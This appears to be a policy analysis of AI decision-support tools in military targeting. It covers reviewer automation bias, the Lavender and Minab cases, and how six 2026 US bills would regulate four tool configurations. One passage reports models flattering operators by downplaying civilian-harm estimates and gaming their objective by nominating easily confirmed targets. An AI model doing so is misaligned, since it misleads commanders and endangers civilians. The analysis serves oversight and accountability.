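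| Knowledge of failure | Can the reviewer describe the tool's commonest mistakes? | Staff believe the tool checks things that it doesn't check |
| Record | Could an outsider work out what the reviewer saw and did? | The log holds only a name and a time |

Time is the easiest of these to measure. An assessor should use the figure from the busiest hour, because a monthly average includes quiet nights. The number of steps in the software is a poor substitute for time. Small Wars Journal, citing The New Yorker, reports that a user of Maven Smart System needs four clicks to get from identifying a target to destroying it, but a careful officer could spend an hour between two of those clicks.

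Extra time does little to help a reviewer who sees only the evidence the tool chose. If B attaches three images to a nomination, they will probably support it, because B picked them for that purpose. The raw drone video is better evidence, even if it is blurred.

An officer can always legally refuse an attack, because the law of war permits armies to strike lawful targets but never obliges them to, as Shereshevsky (2026) points out in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Armies have often left such targets alone for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not attack them all. In Shereshevsky's example, people find a hundred lawful targets in a year and software finds fifty a day. The officer must then refuse, one by one, attacks that nobody previously had the capacity to propose. He considers this a deeper risk than careless approval, though he bases that view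 on theory and not on data.

Knowing how a tool fails means knowing its specific faults, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways list several that researchers have seen in experiments with advanced models. A model may tell its operators what they want to hear, for example by playing down an estimate of civilian harm that would complicate the mission. It may also learn to put forward low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. A reviewer who knows about this second fault will be suspicious of a list full of easily confirmed trucks. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that staff who leave the analysis to software may lose the ability to do it themselves. Reviewers who seem experienced with a tool could therefore be less able to check it than others.

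The other four checks rely on the record. It should show which sources the reviewer opened, for how long, and how often reviewers refused approval. An auditor can then compare the refusals with what was later found on the ground.

### What experiments show about reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because a machine gave it, is called algorithm aversion. In recent experiments, military participants showed less automation bias than critics of military AI expected, but the conditions were very different from those in a busy targeting cell.

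In 2022, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries. They found that overtrust followed a pattern seen with other skills, where people who know a little are the most overconfident. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

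Each participant classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then usually received advice, described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right. In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer by eye.

In those rounds the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the public. These percentages understate how often people follow wrong advice, because the advice was right in many of the trials. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, knowledge of AI and other factors, they estimated that cadets still adopted it 8.3% of the time, less than half the public's rate of 18.2%.

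Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but the measure counts everyone who kept their first answer. That rate is about what one would expect if it included people who had already answered correctly. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer, so the 45% is weak evidence of either.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often, 8.5% against 4.6%, when the experimenters described the source of the advice as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as properly calibrated trust. Trusting a tested source more is generally sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An officer who hears that a tool "passed testing" may likewise check a nomination less carefully, even when it is unlike anything in the test.

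Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a targeting tool in actual use and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky says the team found "no evidence of automation bias in this context" but calls it a single study with clear limitations.

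Detail may have led participants to consider the recommendation more thoughtfully, as the abstract says. But Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely. Greater willingness to approve is an improvement only if the recommendation is correct, and the published summaries do not report how well participants caught incorrect recommendations.

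*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a 2024 experiment with 81 Australian officer cadets. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who might threaten friendly troops. The person carried a rifle in some clips and a camera or phone in others. Some clips had labels that imitated AI object recognition, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to whether the cadets chose correctly. Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that labels could be inaccurate, which may partly explain the result. With 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

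The results of the three experiments are fairly consistent. The American and Australian cadets could see the aircraft or the person for themselves, and the Americans committed to an answer before they received any advice. A reviewer working through B's list sees the machine's answer first and may never see what the machine left out. The experiments therefore support giving reviewers their own evidence and, where possible, having them form a view before the tool shows its answer. They provide little evidence about the forty-fifth nomination of a night shift, because no participant had a queue to clear.

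A better tool may get less scrutiny. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. Rejecting a tool's output does not guarantee safety either. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected its output.

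### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The best-known allegation of token approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. According to +972's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, officers spent about 20 seconds authorising each strike, although they knew that Lavender misidentified people in roughly 10% of cases, and many checked only that the target was a man. *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* (Meyer, 2024) adds that Lavender reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on their resemblance to known militants, and listed as many as 37,000 people at one point. The officers were anonymous, and Meyer's magazine, Fortune, could not verify their accounts.

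If the figures are right, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. About 3,700 of those people would not have been militants, even by the army's own criteria, and checking that each target was male would have removed very few of them.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied that any such system identifies militants, and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Its longer account, IDF (2024), last updated on 19 October 2026, says that an analyst must independently examine the basis of each suggestion and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. A commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the expected harm to civilians. The account also says that neither Lavender nor Gospel may be the sole basis for identifying a target. An Israeli intelligence official similarly told the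 Washington Post, in an article reprinted by NZ Herald, that an officer must sign off any recommendation.

Outside analysts disagree about which version is closer to practice. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the reported checks of under a minute to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. On their reading, Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept. Responsibility would then lie with the people who set the rules rather than with tired reviewers, but the reviewers' approval would be no stronger a safeguard.

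Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) finds the IDF's and the officers' accounts partly compatible, since in both the machine looks first and a person looks afterwards, and asks whether a second analyst really vetted each target. The IDF describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what people did, so both accounts could be accurate. A log of how long each analyst kept a file open and which sources they consulted would settle most of the dispute, but neither side has produced one. The quality of the data is a separate problem. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli army uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, which even a patient analyst would struggle to correct using the same tools.

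The number of strikes alone proves less about human review than critics sometimes suggest. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported in mid-December that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets since 7 October, over 300 a day, and that the army said it used Gospel to select many of them. If a proper check took 15 minutes, 320 targets would need 80 hours of work a day, which a large intelligence service could easily supply. Establishing whether it did so would require evidence about staffing and orders.

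### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. UN and Iranian officials say at least 168 died. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation say some personnel knew within hours that the missiles were American.

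Satellite images show that the school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, but that walls and separate entrances had divided the two by 2017. Images from 2018 show painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had its own website. American targeting data still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

The rest comes from officials who spoke anonymously about an unpublished inquiry. They say that an order for an overwhelming first day, with more than 1,000 targets, left less time to finalise them. Using Maven, staff took several minutes to do work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. One analyst had noticed the changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. It is unclear why some staff at US Central Command, which ran the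 attack, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced the command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory.

Palantir denies that it is responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting weaknesses in the intelligence, and says there is no evidence that its software caused the error. The Los Angeles Times reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the company has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that these have already caught some. If the functions read only the intelligence already in Maven, they are useful but not an independent check, because they would miss information held in other systems, such as the 2019 note.

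Anthropic's role is less clear. Claude was reportedly running inside Maven when the war began, and Small Wars Journal mentions speculation that the model was involved in the attack on the school. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in that strike. A supplier that doesn't know how its model was used can't vouch for the quality of an approval, even if it believes a human gave one.

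The Pentagon has published no findings. Hegseth announced a formal investigation on 13 March and promised to share the truth "when we have it" (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. By September, officials had considered the main report all but complete for months. It was still unreleased on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

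In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe this was the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission's published report isn't binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it.

No public evidence shows that an AI model proposed the school on its own. The site entered Maven with an old classification and appeared among the recommended targets for the first day, and a plain database query could have produced the same mistake. By the officials' account, the approval failed three of the five checks because staff had little time, the decisive evidence was outside the system they were using, and some of them misunderstood what the system would catch. A recent commercial satellite image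 of the site would have shown the walls and the playground. The officials are unsure whether even the civilian-harm team's usual checks would have raised the question.

### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body that holds hearings but does not write laws, heard witnesses on military AI and human rights. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." According to Military Times, she argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She cited Ukraine, where AI has shortened some decisions from hours to minutes. She wanted tests under realistic time pressure that also check whether operators can interrupt a system and investigators can trace its decisions.

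Joseph Chapa, a former officer and a scholar of military ethics, argued that policymakers should ask not only how autonomous a system is, but also whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. Statistical systems can give very different outputs after small changes in their inputs, and the decisions of the more complex ones are hard to reconstruct. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly rejects the idea that the main risks lie in the technology itself or in increasing autonomy.

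Chapa is right about a tool like configuration A, which chooses none of its own steps but can still mislead an analyst. Autonomy still matters for the reviewer, because the more steps a tool chooses, the more evidence it has filtered before the review begins, and the harder it is to check the result independently. An assessor needs answers to Chapa's questions about the tool's reliability before judging how much the reviewer must check before approving.

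Another witness, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, asked how far the Pentagon verifies the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. He wanted a review after each operation to establish whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets. He also cautioned against blaming AI for everything, since it can detect changes in imagery, a capability that was needed at Minab. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, who also testified, proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties include AI's involvement, which they do not currently have to mention. Without such records, a headquarters cannot check whether its reviewers catch errors as it believes they do.

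The hearing opened with a case from Kirkuk in 2004. Nick Ellison, an American squad leader, met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He caught the eye of one, saw panic, and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A report giving the location, the weapon and the gunfire would have made them look like lawful targets. A reviewer at a distant screen often lacks the independent evidence and the authority to wait that Ellison had.

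### How many nominations can four people check?

Suppose configuration B speeds up the river headquarters until it nominates 80 targets an hour, and four officers review them. Each officer gets 20 nominations an hour, or three minutes for each. If one nomination in ten is wrong and a three-minute review catches a quarter of the errors, the officers reject two of the eight wrong nominations each hour and approve the other six.

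A proper independent check takes longer because the officer has to find the raw video, confirm the vehicle's position, look for civilians and perhaps phone the nearest unit. If that takes 15 minutes, each officer completes four checks an hour and the team completes 16. The headquarters must then decide what to do with the other 64 nominations. The table is based on the assumptions that a full check catches every error, that officers never reject a correct nomination, and that errors are spread evenly.

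| What the reviewers do in an hour | Nominations approved | Wrong ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| Look at all 80 for three minutes each | 78 | 6 |
| Check 16 fully and hold the other 64 | About 14 | 0 |
| Check 16 fully and approve the other 64 unread | About 78 | About 6 |
| Bring in 16 more reviewers and check all 80 fully | 72 | 0 |

Under the third option, a headquarters could report that it fully verifies a fifth of its nominations while approving slightly more wrong targets than if its officers had glanced at every nomination (6.4 on average, against 6). Full checks reduce errors only if the unchecked nominations wait. The four officers can't mix the two methods without leaving some nominations unchecked, because quick looks at all of them already fill the hour and each full check takes as long as five quick looks.

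These numbers are invented, and the catch rate matters most. If the reviewers resisted wrong advice as well as the West Point cadets did, they would approve fewer than one wrong nomination an hour. But the cadets could see the aircraft and had already given their own answer. A headquarters can measure its own catch rate by putting known errors into the queue during an exercise and counting how many the reviewers catch. The count should include the last hour of a shift.

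A more accurate tool helps less than its error rate suggests. Suppose the supplier halves the error rate, so that four nominations an hour are wrong, and reviewers catch only one in eight because they now see fewer mistakes. They would approve 3.5 wrong nominations an hour instead of six, which would still add up to 42 over a 12-hour day.

### Exempting tools with a human in the loop

A rule that exempts every tool with a human in the loop would exempt this headquarters whichever row of the table it chose. It would exempt both the officer who checks the raw video and the one who approves 64 nominations unread, because each nomination has a person's name beside it. The rule would also treat B very differently from configuration D, which strikes unless someone objects within three minutes, even though an officer has about three minutes in both cases. The remaining difference is that B's nomination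 waits if nobody answers, while D's order goes out. That difference is valuable, but it shrinks if commanders expect the queue to be empty by morning.

A blanket exemption is therefore too generous for high-consequence tools. An exemption is reasonable only where reviewers can independently check nominations as fast as the tool produces them. In the example, reviewers can check 16 an hour, and a night shift with two reviewers could check eight. This limit depends on the staff as well as the software, so an official can't determine it when buying the tool. The same version of B could qualify at one headquarters and fail at another, or stop qualifying during an offensive, when nominations multiply and reviewers are tired.

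People can be a real safeguard, not just a rubber stamp, when they have their own evidence and the time to use it. The West Point cadets rejected most of the bad advice they received, and the Israeli participants were warier of the software than of human analysts. An official who wants to rely on human approval should ask for last month's approval log and check the minutes per decision, the sources each reviewer opened and the number of refusals. If the headquarters can't supply this information, the official should treat the tool's nominations as unchecked.

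## Draft the restriction and check what it forbids

If a headquarters can't show that its approvals are real decisions, the limit on a tool has to come from a written rule. The drafter must decide what the rule covers, what it requires, what it exempts, who may waive it and when it expires. An exemption or a waiver can matter more than the main clause.

Members of Congress introduced at least six relevant bills between March and July 2026. None had become law by 5 December, but each is a complete draft that an official can test against configurations A to D.

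- The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (S. 4113), which Elissa Slotkin introduced in the U.S. Senate on 17 March, forbids three uses of AI. One is lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".
- The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act* (S. 4656), Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June, sorts tools by consequence. Its definition of a high-consequence application includes "intelligence support to lethal targeting" and "military decision support in time-sensitive operations".
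- The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682), which Mark Kelly introduced in the Senate on 4 June, sets duties for "any autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops, acquires or operates.
- The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697), which Adam Schiff introduced in the Senate on 8 June, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "can identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention or communication.
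- The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (S. 4707), which Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in the Senate the same day, orders a review of "any autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability" and sorts each into one of two levels.
- The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, from Don Beyer, covers any use of force "involving an autonomous weapons system or artificial intelligence-enabled system". Policy Soup's *H.R. 9729 (119th)* (2026) records that it entered the House of Representatives as H.R. 9729 on 16 July.

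None of the six defines an AI agent. Slotkin's bill doesn't define an autonomous weapon system either, but it refers to Directive 3000.09, so officials would probably use the directive's definition.

### What the rule covers

A rule can apply to a weapon, an AI capability, a use of force or a decision. Slotkin's bill applies to weapons, so its lethal-force clause has no effect on software that only advises a headquarters.

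The design and safety requirements in Schiff's bill apply only to weapon systems, and section 10 exempts everything else. Their wording is broader, covering systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action", which would describe B and most planning software without that limit. Like the directive, the bill would cover a program that ranks aircraft inside an air defence battery but not one that ranks vehicles on a headquarters server.

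Kelly's bill adds "artificial intelligence capability" to "weapon system". It does not define a capability, so it also covers B and the payroll software. But its detailed duties concern weapons. Operators must be able to supervise "the operation of the weapon system during mission execution", which means little for a tool that writes a list. The main duty that fits B is to keep records of target selection, and that applies only "to the maximum extent practicable".

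Coons and Reed's bill uses the same pair of terms and then adds an exemption, apparently taken from the directive, for "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". The exemption makes sense in the directive, which is about weapons, but in a bill that also covers AI capabilities, it could exempt nearly all of them. The list's introductory words could instead be read as limiting the exemption to "categories of autonomous weapon systems", but then it would exempt nothing, because every autonomous weapon system is a weapon system. A third reading, probably unintended, would exempt the agentic B because it is "autonomous" but require an under secretary's review for the single-answer chatbot A.

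The same phrase causes a bigger problem in Schiff's bill. Section 7 forbids several kinds of surveillance of people in the United States, and explicitly applies to intelligence analysis and logistics. But section 10's exemption for autonomous systems that are not weapons also covers section 7. Read literally, the bill would let an agent do tracking that would be forbidden with an ordinary database.

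Gillibrand and Beyer avoid the problem by starting from what the software is for. Gillibrand's bill covers AI "used in support of lethal targeting decisions", whether or not the software is a weapon or an agent. Beyer's bill covers uses of force that involve an AI-enabled system, but does not define that term. It would arguably cover a strike if a clerk had used a language model to translate one of the intercepts behind it. But the bill also requires someone to verify "any target of such system", and a translation program has no targets. For tools that only advise, Gillibrand's wording is the better model because it names the decision that the software supports.

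### How single words move the boundary

The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system depends on the words "select and engage". Schiff changes "and" to "or" and adds "identify".

| System | "Select and engage" | "Identify, select, or engage" |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| AI-guided missile that homes on a vehicle an officer picked | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous, because it engages by itself, and also semi-autonomous |
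| Armed vehicle whose camera marks possible targets for the gunner | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous, because it identifies by itself, and also semi-autonomous |
| Headquarters software that ranks targets | Outside, not a weapon system | Outside, not a weapon system |

The double classification matters because Schiff's bill exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they lack the "capability to function as an autonomous weapon system". With "or" in the definition, the homing missile has that capability, so three senior officials would have to approve it before development and again before fielding. The bill also exempts systems whose "sole purpose and outcome" is identifying potential targets, but few weapons have only that purpose. The next sentence of the definition returns to "select and engage", so the drafters may not have meant to cover such missiles.

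An added word can also tighten a familiar standard. The directive requires appropriate levels of human judgment, which a commander can exercise before launch. Slotkin's bill adds "and supervision", which suggests that somebody is still watching afterwards. A drone that flies out of radio contact might meet the directive's standard but not the bill's. *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), a press release from the senator's office, says the bill would ban firing autonomous weapons to kill "without human authorization". But an official applying the law would follow the bill's text, which does not mention authorisation of lethal force, and a supervisor who merely could have stopped a shot has not authorised it.

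The "or" in Kelly's bill helps. The bill creates a repository of incidents, including cases in which an AI capability "selected or engaged" a target against the commander's intent, whether or not anyone carried out the attack. If B nominated a school bus and the reviewing officer rejected it, the headquarters would have to report the nomination. If the bill said "selected and engaged", the repository would contain only the mistakes that nobody caught.

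The nuclear clauses differ mainly in the actions they name. Slotkin's forbids using AI for the "execution" of a launch, and Coons and Reed's forbids using it for the "decision to initiate" one. Under either clause, a tool like B could still rank nuclear targets for an officer. Gillibrand's also forbids using AI for "the selection of targets", which would probably rule out that use. Schiff's forbids removing a human from the chain of decision-making for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions. This covers the advisory steps, but keeping one person somewhere in the chain might be enough to comply.

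### What the rule requires

A ban suits a tool like D, because the whole danger lies in one permission. Senator Gillibrand's bill bans autonomous weapon systems and then lists exceptions, including semi-autonomous weapons, which the ban does not cover. The next subsection allows the department to develop, buy, field or employ a listed system only if the secretary certifies that it meets six conditions, including legal review and limits on time and place. Read literally, the bill would require the secretary's certificate for every homing missile in the inventory. This looks like an accident, because *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section* (2026), from her office, describes narrow exceptions for cybersecurity, force protection, local defence and non-lethal force, and does not mention semi-autonomous weapons.

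More often, a restriction requires a senior official's approval, and the choice of official can determine whether the review is serious. Kelly would assign the review to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today. Coons and Reed would assign it to one under secretary, who would consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before fielding. The directive requires approval from three officials, but for a much smaller set of systems. If "capability" means every AI capability, the under secretary would have to review everything from target-ranking tools to payroll software.

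Coons and Reed's bill has two risk levels, but they do little. A weapon is at level 2 if its failure would pose a moderate to high risk to human life or safety. An AI capability is at level 2 if it uses data protected by privacy law, or if its failure would severely affect the department's ability to perform the capability's mission. Payroll software is automatically at level 2 because it contains personal records. A target-ranking tool is at level 2 only if someone decides that its errors would severely affect the mission, and a strike that destroyed the bridging vehicles but also killed a family in the next house might not meet that test. Both levels get the same review, and the only extra duty for a level 2 capability is a privacy assessment. A drafter who wants tiers should define them by harm to people and attach a different duty to each.

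Of the six bills, only Beyer's requires anything like an independent check. For five years after enactment, a commander or operator would have to verify any target of an AI-enabled system with "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". This is the most useful requirement in the bills, but the wording needs work. It covers who generated the evidence but not who selected it. If B attaches a frame of raw drone video to a nomination, the officer could rely on that frame because a camera generated it, even though B chose it. "Not exclusively" would also admit a machine-written report that an analyst had lightly edited.

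The requirement also sets no limit on the age of the evidence. At Minab, American targeting data still listed the school as part of a Revolutionary Guard facility. If people rather than AI compiled that entry, as seems likely, an officer who checked the site against it would have complied with Beyer's bill. A better clause would require *current* evidence that the tool neither produced *nor selected*.

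Most of the bills require records. Kelly's and Schiff's bills both require records of target selection data, decision logic and operator actions. For B, a drafter should add the searches it ran and the results it left unopened, because a record of the 25 sightings B read would not show an investigator the 35 it skipped. Gillibrand's bill also requires suppliers of designated frontier models to report worrying model behaviour, including "unauthorized autonomous action", within seven days of discovering it. The department must then notify Congress within another seven days.

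Several bills require an off switch. This is valuable for C and D, which keep working when nobody is watching, but it does little to limit B, which has usually finished its list before anyone has a reason to turn it off. Gillibrand's version is the best because it requires the accountable person to have both the authority and the "practical ability" to pause or override the tool. An officer who would have to phone the supplier to do so lacks that practical ability.

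The bills are weakest on the conditions in which reviewers work. Gillibrand's bill entitles the accountable decision-maker to the information needed to understand a significant recommendation, but only "to the extent technically feasible", and a supplier can always claim that its model is opaque. Schiff's bill comes closest to dealing with token approval, because under section 6 testing "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation. If "may" became "shall" and the clause covered headquarters software, testers would have to measure what failed in the worst accounts from Gaza and Minab. Kelly's bill instead requires regular assessments of how well operators can identify targets manually.

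### Who may waive it, what it exempts and when it expires

| Bill | Who may lift or delay the rule | Main exemptions | What expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4113 (Slotkin) | The secretary personally, for the lethal-force clause | None | Each waiver, after a year at most |
| S. 4656 (Gillibrand) | Congress, by a joint resolution on a named system; in extraordinary circumstances the secretary may give notice up to 48 hours after deployment | Local defence against attack, non-lethal force | Each authorisation, after three years |
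| S. 4682 (Kelly) | Nobody, though several duties apply only "when appropriate given system design" | Interceptors with human supervision in their design | Reports to Congress, after six years |
| S. 4697 (Schiff) | Nobody | Cyber tools, unarmed platforms, non-weapons, some missile defence | Nothing |
| S. 4707 (Coons and Reed) | An under secretary, for the updated legal review | Interception of attacks, non-lethal cyber tools, unarmed platforms, non-weapons | Each verification, after three years |
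| H.R. 9729 (Beyer) | Nobody | Missile defence and other systems that intercept weapons | The second-source check, after five years |

Slotkin's waiver has the most demanding condition. The secretary must certify that the probability of a result inconsistent with the commander's intent does not exceed "the documented error rate of trained human operators" doing equivalent work under equivalent conditions. If trained crews misidentify five vehicles in a hundred at night, the weapon may misidentify no more than five in a hundred under the same conditions. The department would have to measure its own operators' error rates, and a unit that has never planted known errors in its queue has no figure to compare. The weak point is that the bill lets the secretary renew a waiver for another year, with no limit on the number of renewals.

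Gillibrand's bill and Coons and Reed's bill treat inaction by Congress in opposite ways. Under Gillibrand's bill, the secretary can petition for a weapon outside the exceptions, but the department may field it only if Congress enacts a resolution naming the system and its missions. Short deadlines stop a committee from stalling the request. One exemption in Coons and Reed's bill covers weapons that nobody monitors continuously. The secretary must decide that such a weapon is safer than the supervised alternatives and notify the defence committees, and can then field it unless a committee objects within 30 days.

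Coons and Reed's bill is also probably missing a word. It lets the under secretary temporarily waive an updated legal review "for longer than one year" during a conflict or for a compelling national interest. The drafters almost certainly meant "no longer than". As written, the clause sets no upper limit on the waiver, and it could apply to the tools that change fastest in wartime.

Exemptions for missile defence are reasonable because a crew may have only seconds to respond, but they can cover a whole system or only certain engagements. Beyer's exemption covers any "United States missile defense system", whatever its target. Aegis, the system on the ship that shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, now also defends against ballistic missiles, so it would presumably be exempt even when firing at an aircraft. Gillibrand's exemption covers supervised autonomous weapons only when they engage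 objects, in local defence, to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks. This wording is longer, but it keeps the system's other uses under the rule.

Expiry dates have the same weakness as other fixed dates. Beyer's second-source check would lapse after five years whether or not reviewers had become better at catching errors. A rule could instead last until the department shows in exercises that reviewers catch a stated share of errors. The way a bill cites another rule also matters when that rule changes. Slotkin ties her bill to the directive "dated January 25, 2023", so the update that President Trump ordered in June would not change what the law requires. Beyer's bill refers to the directive "or any successor regulation", so a weaker successor would weaken the guidance that his bill builds on.

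### What each bill would do to the four configurations

No court or official has interpreted these bills, so the entries below are interpretations of the text. They assume that the headquarters uses A, B and C to find targets for attack, and that D sends its order to a launcher that fires on receipt. "Conditions" means "permitted with conditions."

| Bill | A: answers one question | B: drafts a target list | C: offers options, moves a drone | D: strikes unless someone objects |
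|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4113 (Slotkin) | Permitted: s. 2(b)(3) covers only autonomous weapons | Permitted: same clause | Permitted: same clause | Unclear: s. 2(b)(3), is a three-minute veto enough judgment and supervision? |
| S. 4656 (Gillibrand) | Conditions: s. 3(a)(2)(B), supports lethal targeting | Conditions: same clause | Conditions: same clause | Forbidden: s. 6(a)(3), unless Congress authorises it under s. 8 |
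| S. 4682 (Kelly) | Conditions: s. 3(b), mainly records | Conditions: same clause | Conditions: same clause | Conditions: s. 3(b), plus certification under s. 4 if it can run unsupervised |
| S. 4697 (Schiff) | Permitted: s. 10(d)(5), not a weapon | Permitted: same clause | Permitted: s. 10(b) and (d)(5) | Forbidden unless a commander has already authorised the target: s. 3(c)(1)(B) |
| S. 4707 (Coons and Reed) | Unclear: new s. 4577(c)(2) covers it, (d)(9) may exempt it | Unclear: same clauses | Unclear: same clauses, and (d)(4) exempts the drone | Unclear: (e)(3), is the human judgment "appropriate"? |
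| H.R. 9729 (Beyer) | Unclear: new s. 130g(a), does the strike "involve" A? | Conditions: s. 130g(a)(3), second source | Conditions: same clause | Forbidden as set up for five years: s. 130g(a)(3); then permitted with oversight: (a)(2) |

Only Gillibrand's bill clearly imposes substantial duties on A, B and C, and it treats all three alike. Beyer's bill would require an officer to check B's nominations, which is a closer fit for B. No bill limits C's power to take a drone away from another unit. Two of the bills exempt unarmed platforms, and the others do not mention sensors.

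The entries for D would change if the order went to a gun crew. D would then arguably not be part of an autonomous weapon, so Slotkin's clause and Schiff's requirements would not apply. Gillibrand's section 4 would still apply, because it states as policy that AI may not "substitute for accountable human judgment" in decisions on the use of force. Beyer's verification duty would also apply, since it covers the use of force whether a person or a machine fires. Beyer's oversight clause is weaker. It accepts any one of "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", so an officer who watches D and does nothing would comply.

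### The defence authorisation act

If any of this wording becomes law soon, it will probably be in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets military policy and spending limits. The Institute for Law & AI counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal 2026, including one for a standard way to assess the models the Pentagon already uses.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version for fiscal 2027 (S. 4784) largely follows Coons and Reed and takes substantial parts from Kelly, according to Arms Control Today. It would require systems that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", write the directive's review process into law, and set up an incident repository. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reads it as essentially banning lethal force "without incorporation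 of appropriate levels of human judgment", so the ban's scope again depends on what counts as "appropriate". S. 4784 would forbid using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it omits Gillibrand's ban on using AI for nuclear targeting. Arms Control Today says the rest of the text largely supports the Pentagon's plans for AI agents. The first thing to check in S. 4784 is whether it keeps Coons and Reed's exemption for systems that are not weapons.

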